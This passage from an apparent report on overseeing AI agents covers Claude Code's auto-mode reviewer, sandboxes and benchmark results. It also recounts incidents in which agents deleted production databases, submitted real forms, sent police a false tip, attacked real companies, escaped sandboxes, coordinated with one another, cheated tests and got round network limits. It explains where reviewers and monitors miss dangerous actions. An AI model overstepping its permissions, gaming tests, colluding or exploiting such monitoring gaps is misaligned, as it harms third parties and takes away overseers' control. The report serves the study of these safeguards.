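If BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount, or found no acceptable action, control returned to the hand-written rules. The developers and the company that ran the building controls could also switch BCOOLER off if they disliked its choices. In either case, someone had to switch it back on by hand.

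### Results and problems at the two sites

The team compared BCOOLER with the hand-written rules by alternating between them daily for about three months at each site. They discarded the first two hours of data after every switch, so that one controller's lingering effects would not count in the other's results. They compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. This is much better evidence than Google's comparison with past performance, because both controllers ran in the same season and on the same machines.

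BCOOLER used about 9% less energy than the hand-written rules at one site and 13% less at the other. Those rules were a fairly strong baseline, since engineers had tuned them while preparing the buildings for the trial. The savings were larger in cool weather and when demand was low. The tests ran between the cooler and warmer seasons, so savings might be smaller in a hot summer. Performance improved during the trials, but Luo and colleagues can't say whether that came from learning, software fixes or the autumn weather.

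On safety, BCOOLER kept sensor readings within their limits most of the time, at a rate comparable to the hand-written rules. Because the building managers tolerated small violations, the trial did not test whether a learning agent could avoid them entirely. It also provides little evidence about rare disasters, since the typical failure was water slightly outside its permitted temperature.

Writing the limits down was difficult. Managers could easily tell whether something was wrong in a given situation, but they had never needed to list every such situation in mathematical form. The final list had 59 limits on actions and 24 on sensor readings. Some conflicted, and at times the filter rejected every candidate. The team also found that the hand-written rules had sometimes done things that BCOOLER's limits prohibited. The team worked with Trane to relax the limits.

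That is a reasonable way to fix a bad rule, but a company that loosens limits whenever they hinder the agent could also remove a necessary one. Here the developers had people who knew the equipment to help them tell which limits were necessary.

The limits also applied to sensor readings, which can differ from the real conditions. At one point a sensor inside a chiller read 2 °F higher than the main sensor for the building's water supply. BCOOLER learned that it could set the chiller to 47 °F and still satisfy a 45 °F limit at the main sensor. Luo and colleagues count this as a useful correction for a badly calibrated sensor, but if the main sensor was the faulty one, the building would have received water that was too warm while every check passed.

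The networks also predicted only 15 minutes ahead, but a chiller could not switch on and off more than once every two hours, so the controller might shut down a chiller that it would need an hour later. The developers used a separate set of hand-written rules to decide how many chillers to run.

The old controller's logs were nearly useless for part of the training. Because the controller followed fixed rules, it had kept making the same choices, and the networks learned to predict energy use without using the proposed action. The team found this by testing whether the predictions changed sensibly when one setting changed. For example, running two chillers when one would do should raise the predicted energy use. They eventually trained only on data from BCOOLER's own operation, even though they had roughly ten times as much from the old controller.

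This supports Branwen's second argument, that acting gives a system better data than watching does. The support is modest because the trials were too short to test each change separately. The result also suggests a compromise for the database agent, in which an administrator could run a few chosen experiments for it. This would give the agent varied data without giving it control.

### When advice itself does harm

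A large hospital trial gives reason to doubt that advice is harmless just because the adviser changes nothing itself. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) tested automatic messages telling clinicians that a patient had acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function.

The alert applied a standard definition of the condition to patients' records. It did not choose a sequence of actions or learn from experience, so the trial is evidence about what advice can do in a hospital, but not about the quality of advice from reinforcement learning.

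*Randomized trial of AKI alerts in hospitalized patients* (2020), the trial's dataset, covers 6,030 adults at six hospitals, four of them teaching hospitals. A computer randomly assigned each patient to alerts or usual care. According to the NHS summary of the trial, 21.3% of patients in the alert group died, needed dialysis or had their acute kidney injury get worse within 14 days, compared with 20.9% in the usual care group. The relative risk was 1.02 (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.13), so the alerts made no clear difference overall.

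The two non-teaching hospitals had a very different result. Physician's Weekly reports that 15.6% of patients with alerts died there, compared with 8.6% of those without.

Because patients were randomly assigned, an unrecorded difference between them is an unlikely explanation, but the finding still calls for caution. It comes from two of the six hospitals, and dividing a trial into enough parts will sometimes produce a large difference by chance. The cause is also unknown. Across the whole trial, the alerts led only to slight changes in care, such as more urine tests and more frequent measurement of kidney function. In their paper on a simulated ward, Festor and colleagues mention a kidney alert that worsened outcomes in use. If they mean this trial, that description fits the non-teaching hospitals but not the trial as a whole.

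Other trials leave it unclear whether alerts cause harm. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients. Alerts were not associated with lower mortality, but they were associated with less worsening of the kidney injury. Clinicians who received them consulted kidney specialists more often, used more dialysis, and prescribed less of a class of painkillers that can damage the kidneys. Some of these changes probably help patients, but others, such as unnecessary dialysis, carry risks.

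Whether a trial is randomised also seems to affect its results. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, a later randomised trial, reports that seven earlier non-randomised trials out of ten found better outcomes with alerts. The three randomised trials were less favourable, and one of them found more dialysis among surgical patients. A hospital that relied on the non-randomised trials would have expected a clear benefit.

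An approval gate would not have addressed this kind of harm. The experiments on reviewers measured whether people reject bad proposals, but a correct alert can still lead to a worse decision. For example, the database agent could accurately report that the disk is nearly full, and a hurried administrator could respond by deleting the wrong files. Shadow running would also miss the problem, because nobody sees the advice. To find it, the company would have to show the advice to only some administrators and compare what happened to the database in each group.

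There is much less field evidence of this kind for learned advice. Rawat's 2026 survey describes documented uses of reinforcement learning in the field as rare. Its cases come from areas such as online recommendations, pricing, stock control and building cooling, and none concerns medical treatment or power grids. Field trials in those two areas may still exist, but the simulated ward used by Festor and colleagues can't replace one.

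### Rules that favour advisory use

Some laws nevertheless regulate advisory systems less strictly. In the United States, section 520(o) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act excludes certain clinical software from the definition of a medical device. The software must support a health professional's decision, and the professional must be able to review the basis for its recommendations independently rather than rely mainly on them. The exclusion does not cover software that analyses medical images. Requiring that a person can judge the advice is sensible, but the exclusion doesn't also require evidence that patients do better when their doctors receive it.

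The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI but does not confine it to advice. The high-risk category includes safety components in the supply of electricity, as well as many medical devices. Once the duties for that category apply, Article 14 will require designs that let people oversee a system, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. A system can meet these requirements and still act without prior approval.

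Neither EU nor American law bans systems from learning after release, but both make unplanned changes harder. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to reduce the risk that a system's biased outputs feed back into its later inputs. Under the Act, a substantial modification requires a new assessment, unless the developer specified the change in advance and the original assessment covered it. American law similarly lets a medical device maker get a plan of future changes approved, then make those changes without a new application. A controller like BCOOLER, which gets new networks every day, would need a plan that covered the retraining procedure, since no regulator could examine each day's version before it went into use.

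## Permission rules, sandboxes and automated reviewers in use

European law will require that people be able to stop a high-risk AI system, but it leaves developers to decide which of an agent's actions need checking and who checks them. Much of the public evidence on those choices is about Claude Code, because Anthropic has published usage figures for it and outside researchers have tested its checks.

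### One command's path through the checks

Suppose a developer is using Claude Code in auto mode, in which an automated reviewer replaces most approval prompts. The developer asks it to "clear out the old test tables", and the agent proposes a shell command that would delete every table whose name starts with "test" on a database server that several teams share.

Claude Code first compares a command with its permission rules, which can allow a type of action, forbid it, or require the user's approval. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, tools that only read or search run without further checks. Edits to files inside the project folder do too, because people can review the changes later through version control, which keeps earlier versions of files. Auto mode also applies narrow rules, such as one that allows a code-formatting program, but it sets aside rules broad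 enough to let the agent run any code, since the most dangerous commands would otherwise run without the reviewer checking them.

No narrow rule covers deleting tables, so the command goes to the reviewer. The developer asked for something like this but didn't say whose tables or which server, and the deletion may be irreversible. Anthropic designed the reviewer to block such commands. The agent then receives the refusal with a reason and might list the tables and ask the developer which ones to delete.

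If the reviewer wrongly allows the command, a sandbox may still stop it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) describes Claude Code's optional sandbox, which lets the agent write only to its starting folder and subfolders. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that the sandbox also limits connections to approved internet domains. If the shared server is not on the approved list, the command can't reach it, even if someone approved the command.

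The developer decides on an action only when a rule requires a prompt, the agent asks for permission, or the automated reviewer keeps refusing. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If it has no interface for asking a person, it shuts down instead.

Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans in August 2026. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that, from version 2.1.283, new terminal sessions start in auto mode on every plan. On 22 October Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow.

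### Enforced limits and instructions

Yan mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to. Her instruction depended on the agent following it, because no other program enforced it. In a sandbox, the operating system rejects a forbidden write whatever the agent decides.

In auto mode, when the reviewer blocks a command, the agent is also told not to look for a way around the block. The reviewer checks only certain types of action, so if the agent ignores that instruction, its next attempt may go unchecked. The reviewer runs separately from the agent, so the agent can't simply ignore a refusal, but the reviewer is a language model and can misjudge a command.

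Permission settings need protection too. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, Claude Code ignores a project's own settings file if the file would turn on auto mode or turn off permission checks. Otherwise, a stranger could publish a project that removed the checks for anyone who opened it with the agent.

A program can enforce a permission rule reliably and still apply it to the wrong tools. Yan built a program that uses a language model to label what each tool can do, such as deleting or spending, based on the tool's name and description. On 100 unfamiliar tools, the model's main label matched the human one 90% of the time, but its full set of labels matched only 69%. If a tool both archives and deletes records and the model labels only the archiving, a rule against deletion won't stop it. The human labels were based on the same descriptions, so they would also miss anything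 a description left out.

### Network limits and short-lived credentials

Network limits matter most for irreversible actions, such as leaking customer records. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has no network access in its sandbox by default. Most real work needs some network access, though, and Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability.

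A list of approved sites also doesn't control what the agent sends to them. In one case inside Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. A company's developers may need that site every day, so such a list would probably have allowed the connection. The automated reviewer blocked the attempt because of what the agent was about to publish.

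Credentials limit what an agent can do once it has connected. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud services, acts under a managed identity, a software account that uses temporary access tokens issued by Azure instead of a permanent password. Administrators choose which resources the account may read or change. If the agent lacks a permission it needs, it can ask a user for temporary access.

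Short-lived credentials mainly limit the damage from theft. If the database agent accidentally publishes a token that expires after an hour, an intruder has at most an hour to use it, whereas a password might work for years. If the database accepts connections only from the company's own network, an outsider can't use the token directly. But an hour is long enough for the agent to delete every table by mistake, and automatic renewal gives it another hour. To limit the damage from the agent's own mistakes, an administrator could allow it to delete data only during a ten-minute repair and give it read-only access for the rest of the day.

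### What the usage records show

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This rate alone doesn't show whether users are careless, because it depends heavily on how many of the prompts are dangerous. If 10 of 1,000 prompts are dangerous, a user who judges them all correctly approves 99%, while a user who refuses 30 at random approves fewer, 97%, but still lets nearly all the dangerous ones through. To measure carelessness, researchers need to know which prompts were dangerous, as Anthropic did when it planted dangerous commands among the prompts of 1,053 testers.

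The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely than single commands. That is plausible, but people may also reject a plan because they want to revise it, while a routine command leaves little to revise. The approval rate for permission prompts rose from an earlier 93% to 97%, which could mean that people became less attentive or that the agent made fewer bad proposals.

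People's settings are clearer evidence that they avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. Of the people who use Claude Code from the command line, 49.5% have written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic puts rules that allow every command at 5%, and rules that allow a programming language such as Python at 43%. The second type is almost as permissive as the first, since a Python program can also delete files or contact a server.

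These figures don't show how many people took an unreasonable risk. Someone who switches off the checks inside a disposable virtual machine may be safer than someone who approves each command on a production server. Anthropic doesn't report how many of these sessions ran in a sandbox.

### What practitioners say they do

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports an August and September survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Sixty-four per cent said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. By type, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services.

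Developers who reviewed the agent's code carefully were not much more careful about its actions than other developers. Among those who checked most or all of the code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that may be due to chance. Reviewing code may not prepare people to judge actions, because a command can delete data or reveal a password without leaving a trace in the finished code. Only 20% said they kept or checked a log of what the agent did.

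Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users could both hear about more problems and approve more actions. The survey was taken at one point in time, so it can't show what caused the difference.

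*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a later survey of 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6% said they paid more attention to requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, which would be a sensible use of limited attention.

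Many also named things they would never allow, with 61.7% naming access to sensitive data and 56.1% naming full administrator rights. The survey doesn't show whether people keep to these limits in practice.

These survey figures are all self-reported by people who chose to take part, and they measure something different from Anthropic's records. A person can truthfully report reading every request and still approve 97% of them. Wu, Wermke and colleagues also point out that approving a familiar, low-risk action without close review can be reasonable, so the 64% is not a count of mistakes.

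When developers were asked what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, two-thirds of the 175 usable answers mentioned reliability, and 59% mentioned firmer limits, a clearer view of the agent's actions, or a way to undo them. These developers seem to want help supervising agents as well as agents that make fewer mistakes.

### How the automated reviewer decides

Anthropic's automated reviewer receives the user's messages and the exact actions the agent proposes. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations because a persuasive one might lead the reviewer to a bad decision. It also withholds the output of the agent's tools, since a web page or file might contain instructions planted by an attacker. A separate program scans that output and warns the agent about anything that looks malicious.

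This design can leave the reviewer without relevant information. Suppose the database agent runs a query showing that the billing team owns a table called "test_invoices", then proposes to delete the table anyway. The reviewer receives the deletion command but not the query result, so it may have no evidence that the table belongs to another team.

The reviewer has more than 20 default rules for what to block. They cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, and bypassing safeguards on shared systems. The reviewer then checks whether the user authorised the action. It is supposed to treat "can we fix this?" as a question rather than permission to start changing things.

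The reviewer should never approve sending code or passwords to an outside destination, even if the user clearly requests it. Anthropic requires users who want to do this to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. The reviewer also checks tasks that one agent hands to another, because the second agent would otherwise treat them as the user's own instructions.

The decision has up to two stages. In the first, the model gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, the same model reasons through the case before deciding. In Anthropic's early tests, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees, and adding the second stage reduced that to 0.4%. But the second stage also raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%, measured on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions.

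With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In the cases it missed, the reviewer usually identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some proposed code changes has not necessarily agreed to overwriting the project's history.

### Adversarial tests and flagged sessions

Anthropic later hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to insert artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some of the attacks that had succeeded, and Anthropic improved the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the systems it was protecting. Apollo then tested the reviewer again, including on attacks it hadn't shared with Anthropic.

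The reviewer's overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. This result includes attacks that Anthropic had used to improve the reviewer, which could exaggerate the improvement. But among the attacks Anthropic had not received, the reviewer also caught about half of those it had previously missed, while missing about 2% of those it had previously caught. This is good evidence that the changes helped with new attacks of a similar kind. These results don't show how often the reviewer misses dangerous actions in everyday use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find the reviewer's weaknesses.

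A second outside test examined prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, made 720 attempts against three recent Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. However, with permission checks switched off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, or less than once per 720 attempts. The models resisted almost all the attacks without the reviewer, so the test provides little evidence of how much protection the reviewer added.

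Anthropic also compared auto mode with manual approval in real sessions from May and June 2026. It included only sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how serious any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 2.4% of flagged auto-mode sessions and 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval.

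These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose people ran 10,000 sessions in each mode, and the safety systems flagged 100 manual sessions and 400 auto-mode ones. At the reported rates, about 6 of the manual sessions and 10 of the auto-mode ones would contain serious unrequested harm. Auto mode would have the worse record whenever the systems flagged its sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. Anthropic doesn't report how often the systems flagged each mode, so readers can't tell whether this happened.

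Users also chose the mode themselves. Auto mode was not yet the default, and some users may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, which would raise the rate of serious harm in manual sessions even if their reviews were good. Others may have called their sessions "manual" while a broad rule let most commands run without a prompt. Assigning the mode at random and grading a random sample of all sessions would avoid both problems.

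### What AmPermBench measured

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), the first independent test of auto mode, reported a much worse result. Claude Code worked through 128 requests from a new benchmark, AmPermBench, to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files, all in an isolated environment. It attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142, a miss rate of 81%.

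The benchmark makes it hard to judge what the user's request covers. A user might say "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention" when jobs with very similar names belong to other people or tickets. The reviewer must work out which job the user meant without seeing the list the agent has just read. Permitted and forbidden targets are often easier to tell apart in ordinary work, so 81% is not a good estimate of auto mode's usual miss rate.

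Vague instructions alone don't explain why the reviewer missed so many over-reaching actions. It missed 80.8% of them at the most explicit instruction level, 72.7% at the second most explicit, and 87.8% at the vaguest. The similarity between permitted and forbidden targets may have mattered more. The reviewer also seemed better at noticing large operations than a precise action against one wrong target, though Ji and colleagues caution that differences between the tasks partly explain this pattern.

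The other large influence is that auto mode doesn't review edits to files inside the project folder. Separating those edits from the actions it did review gives this breakdown:

| Type of action | Over-reaching, blocked | Over-reaching, allowed | Authorised, blocked | Authorised, allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed, mostly shell commands | 27 | 64 | 22 | 47 |
| File edits, not reviewed | 0 | 51 | 0 | 42 |
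| All | 27 | 115 | 22 | 89 |

The reviewer therefore missed 64 of the 91 over-reaching actions it examined, or 70%. It never examined the other 51 that it missed. It also blocked 22 of the 69 authorised actions it examined, or 32%, far more than the 0.4% that Anthropic found in ordinary work. On these tasks, the reviewer was too lenient and also poor at distinguishing permitted actions from forbidden ones.

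Most of the unreviewed misses came from one task. When the agent couldn't find the program for deleting stored files, it often edited the list of files directly. That counted as deletion because the simulated storage service kept its records in that list. In many companies, editing a file in a project folder would not delete anything from a remote storage service. But some projects contain files that control servers or feed other programs, and an unreviewed edit to one of those could do real damage. Excluding the storage task, auto mode still missed 37 of 58 over-reaching actions (64%).

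The test is also limited because it used one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and ran each request once. A second model decided which actions went too far, and a person who checked 50 of its decisions agreed with 44. The results are for auto mode as it was in April 2026, before Anthropic announced the improvements that followed Apollo's attacks.

### Later tests and a different kind of review

Later studies examined related questions but did not repeat AmPermBench. *Ajar* (2026) tested auto mode's decisions on single actions. In one scenario, a rent update, auto mode allowed the correct action and refused the two incorrect versions that the agent proposed. But when the user's own message contained the instruction for an action, auto mode allowed every action tested. This fits its design, which treats the user's messages as evidence of consent, but it suggests that auto mode offers limited protection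 against a user's mistaken orders.

Automated reviewers, like people reading approval prompts, usually judge a command by its text, which may not show what will happen if the command runs a script. Wu, Chen and colleagues propose Caper, which first runs each command in an isolated environment and records what changes. A reviewer then reads a short report of the changes and either keeps the result or restores the earlier state.

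Researchers compared Caper with six existing systems on 682 ordinary development tasks in which an agent might cause harm. Agents caused harm in 6.7% of runs with Caper and in 14.8% to 21.2% of runs with the other systems. One of those systems was Claude Code's auto mode, but the researchers replaced Anthropic's reviewing model with one from OpenAI, so the result doesn't measure Anthropic's current product. In a second set of tests, Caper blocked only 1% of harmless commands that looked identical to dangerous ones. Each system attempted each task only once.

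Caper can undo changes only inside its isolated environment, so it switches off outside network access during the trial run. If an agent tried to delete tables on a shared server, the report would show the attempted connection but not which tables the agent would have deleted. To find that out, the company would have to put a copy of the database inside the isolated environment.

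## Incidents in which agents acted on real systems

Sandboxes, permission rules and reviewers protect a live system only if they are switched on and set up correctly. In incidents from 2025 and 2026, agents deleted databases, submitted real forms, and broke into the computers of organisations unrelated to their tasks. Often several safeguards failed together. One way to sort the cases is by which safeguard would have prevented the harm even if the agent had made the same choices.

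### Permissions the task did not need

In 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software conference SaaStr, was building a product with the coding agent from Replit, an online programming service. During a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything, the agent erased the production database, which held more than 1,200 records. @IT, a Japanese technology site, reports that Lemkin had told the agent 11 times not to make changes, and that the agent judged that recreating the tables was the cleanest fix. Lemkin later restored the data with a rollback, which the agent had told him would not work.

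The agent could erase the database only because it still had permission to change it, although the eleven ignored instructions make the incident look like disobedience. A freeze is easy to enforce because the agent needs only read access while the freeze lasts.

In the second case, an engineer at Amazon's cloud division was using Kiro, the company's own AI coding tool, to fix a minor bug in a service that shows customers what they spend. According to @IT, Kiro had an operator's permissions and chose to delete the production environment and rebuild it. The service was down for 13 hours in one of Amazon's Chinese regions.

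Amazon disputes that AI caused the outage. It blames misconfigured access controls, which gave the engineer's role broader permissions than intended, and argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with a person working by hand. Narrower permissions would have prevented the outage. But a person fixing a minor bug would probably not have deleted the whole environment, so excessive permissions can be more dangerous when an agent has them than when an engineer does.

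In a third case, from December 2025, a user asked Claude Code to tidy up the packages in an old project. Claude Code ran a deletion command that covered the user's entire home directory, including stored passwords, and the user could not recover the data. A sandbox that let the agent write only inside the project folder would have stopped the command. @IT appears to have drawn these cases from a collection by Docker, which sells software for isolating programs and so has a commercial interest in promoting sandboxes.

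### Instructions that no program enforced

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published a report on Claude models that had acted on real websites during internal evaluations and its own use of the models. Search Engine Journal describes two cases that involved forms. In one, an unreleased research model was supposed to use a practice copy of a government form. The copy failed to load, or the model closed it by accident, and the model submitted the real form instead. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final submission. It submitted the form several times, apparently because it expected another confirmation page.

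Both incidents could have happened without any intent to disobey. An agent can stop before the final step only if it knows which step that is, and real websites don't always make that clear. A browser tool that blocked all submissions to live sites would have worked whether or not the model identified the final step. The practice copy had a similar weakness, because the model could still reach the original when the copy failed.

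Instructions can also omit a needed restriction. While working through example tasks on randomly chosen webpages, Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide, claiming to remember seeing someone near a street named on the page. Its instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms. Based on the transcript, Anthropic thinks the model was making up sample content and not trying to deceive anyone, but a detective who received the tip would have had no way of knowing that. The police department's software marked the tip as spam and never passed it on.

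In other cases from the same report, models worked around restrictions that had stopped them. One exploited a flaw in a university's server after an analysis tool returned an error, and others obtained public data that government bodies charge for. Anthropic notes that many of its cases began with an unclear or impossible task.

In an SC Media commentary, Ziv Karliner recommends testing what an agent does when its task is blocked or a tool fails, as happened with the government form. Karliner runs a company that sells security for AI agents and would profit from such tests, but the October cases support his advice.

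Anthropic has since added tools that detect and block this behaviour, and in the company's tests they blocked every reported case. This is weak evidence that they would block new cases, because the developers already knew what the reported ones looked like. Blocking also helps only before a form is submitted, because a submitted form is hard to take back.

### Tests with an internet connection nobody knew about

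Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden text. Irregular, an outside company, ran the test environments. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. In its test that same month, the UK AI Security Institute had opened the connection on purpose.

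Anthropic first explained the attacks by saying that the models had taken their prompts at face value and concluded that any company they could reach was part of the exercise. On 9 September, it withdrew this explanation, saying that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what the models had written. By then, its researchers had rerun the models from points partway through the incidents, changing the evidence they saw to test whether their actions changed.

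| Model | Outcome | What its reasoning said about the target | Behaviour in reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Took credentials, downloaded user data and deleted records at one company | Real, but presumably part of the exercise | Attacked much less often when clues showed that nobody had authorised it |
| Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then entered a security company's database | Simulated | Continued despite stronger signs that the internet was real; stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous |
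| Internal research model | Broke into one company's application | At first a copy of the whole internet, later real | Continued in most reruns, although it had stopped in the original |

Opus 4.7's mistake was that it almost never questioned whether it was allowed to attack the real company, which had the same name as the fictional target. The reruns suggest that a prompt listing the permitted targets might have prevented much of the damage.

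Mythos 5's behavior is harder to interpret. Early in its run, it wrote that publishing the software would be a real attack if the internet was real. It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026. When researchers gave separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, without the earlier steps, the copies were much more likely to take it as a sign that the system was real. The model also sometimes noted that its next step would work whether or not the environment was real. Anthropic concludes that the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. There may be no clear answer to what it "really" believed, but whether the internet was real affected its actions much less than its written reasoning implied.

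The most encouraging part of the July disclosure was that the internal model stopped. Anthropic now thinks this may have been luck, because the model kept attacking in most reruns.

In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and the newer models Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. The newer models always stated first that the environment was simulated. They were correct, so these percentages may not predict what they would do on the real internet.

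Several ordinary safeguards were missing. Nobody checked every route to the internet before the tests or monitored the logs during them. The prompts did not specify which systems were off limits, and the models ran without their usual classifiers, as they did in the institute's test.

Anthropic later checked which of its monitors would have caught the three July incidents. Its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, and the automated reviewer from Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three. A monitor that read the models' reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident because it concluded from that reasoning that the environment was simulated. The auto-mode reviewer does not receive the models' reasoning.

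### Isolation that agents broke

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI escaped a sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest outside account. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

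OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages and files, and sent more than 70,000 of these. Roughly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of its production servers, obtained production credentials and some internal data, and copied four private code repositories. Agents later took administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

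The agents were trying to pass the test, and many had an impossible task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other came from those 198. Most of these agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating. They continued because they wrongly expected the scoring program to check how they had found it as well. The attack therefore did not improve their scores.

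Unlike Mythos 5, some of these agents wrote plainly that they were attacking a real company without permission. One stopped because it decided it should not harm real infrastructure, then carried on after another agent posted "GO", which it treated as authorisation. An approval step gives no protection if any other agent can approve. Other agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

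OpenAI did not apply some of its safeguards to this test, including its programs for monitoring agents' reasoning. The company says the current version of these programs would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. It also reports that the instructions and surrounding software of its public products can reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI ran these tests itself after the event and had improved its monitoring with hindsight, so the results probably overstate what the safeguards would have done in July.

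People also received warnings and did not act on them. In late May an OpenAI team saw an agent using the shared messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the ExploitGym agents, and they decided the test could continue. On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that agents had gained administrator access to an internal service. They repaired the service, and security tests resumed two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treats these missed signs as the main news in OpenAI's report. A better sandbox would have helped, and so would a rule against putting agents that escape one sandbox into another until somebody understands how they escaped.

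### The training run of 20 September

By September OpenAI had tightened its controls, but an agent got around them during a training run. It was trying to identify the author of a blog post from a few clues, using a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it found a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. The damage was slight compared with July's, but the incident showed problems with both the restrictions and the response.

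OpenAI had written a safety case, a structured argument that the training was safe enough to run. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes the company on the safety case's two assumptions, that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption proved false when the agent reached an outside service. The second held in this instance, as the monitor raised an alert about 15 minutes later and a person began reviewing it three minutes after that.

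The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't. Staff were unsure whether they were supposed to stop it, and somebody stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer had acknowledged the alert. In August OpenAI had said that for the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. If this alert was in that category, staff took about five times as long as they should have.

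OpenAI also says that the training already penalised this behaviour correctly. A penalty alone was not enough, as with the Atari agents that Saunders and colleagues trained. It does not stop an action already under way, though it may change the agent's later behaviour.

### What the companies changed

After the July incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. After the September incident, it paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. By 1 December, OpenAI was describing that pause in the past tense, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report. This suggests the pause had ended by then, but does not establish when or for which models.

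OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was not among the models in the paused training. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reports that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and would push ahead with a task without asking the user's permission.

On 28 September OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run, meaning one that trains the most advanced models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases, like those in aviation and nuclear power, as a goal that AI developers cannot yet meet with the same rigour. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, sets out how the process would work:

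- The training team explains how it will discourage bad behaviour, contain the model and monitor it.
- A colleague outside the team writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument, and the team has to answer it.
- Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.
- Training pauses automatically if nobody responds in time to a high-priority alert.
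- After a serious incident, the company investigates the cause and publishes its findings.

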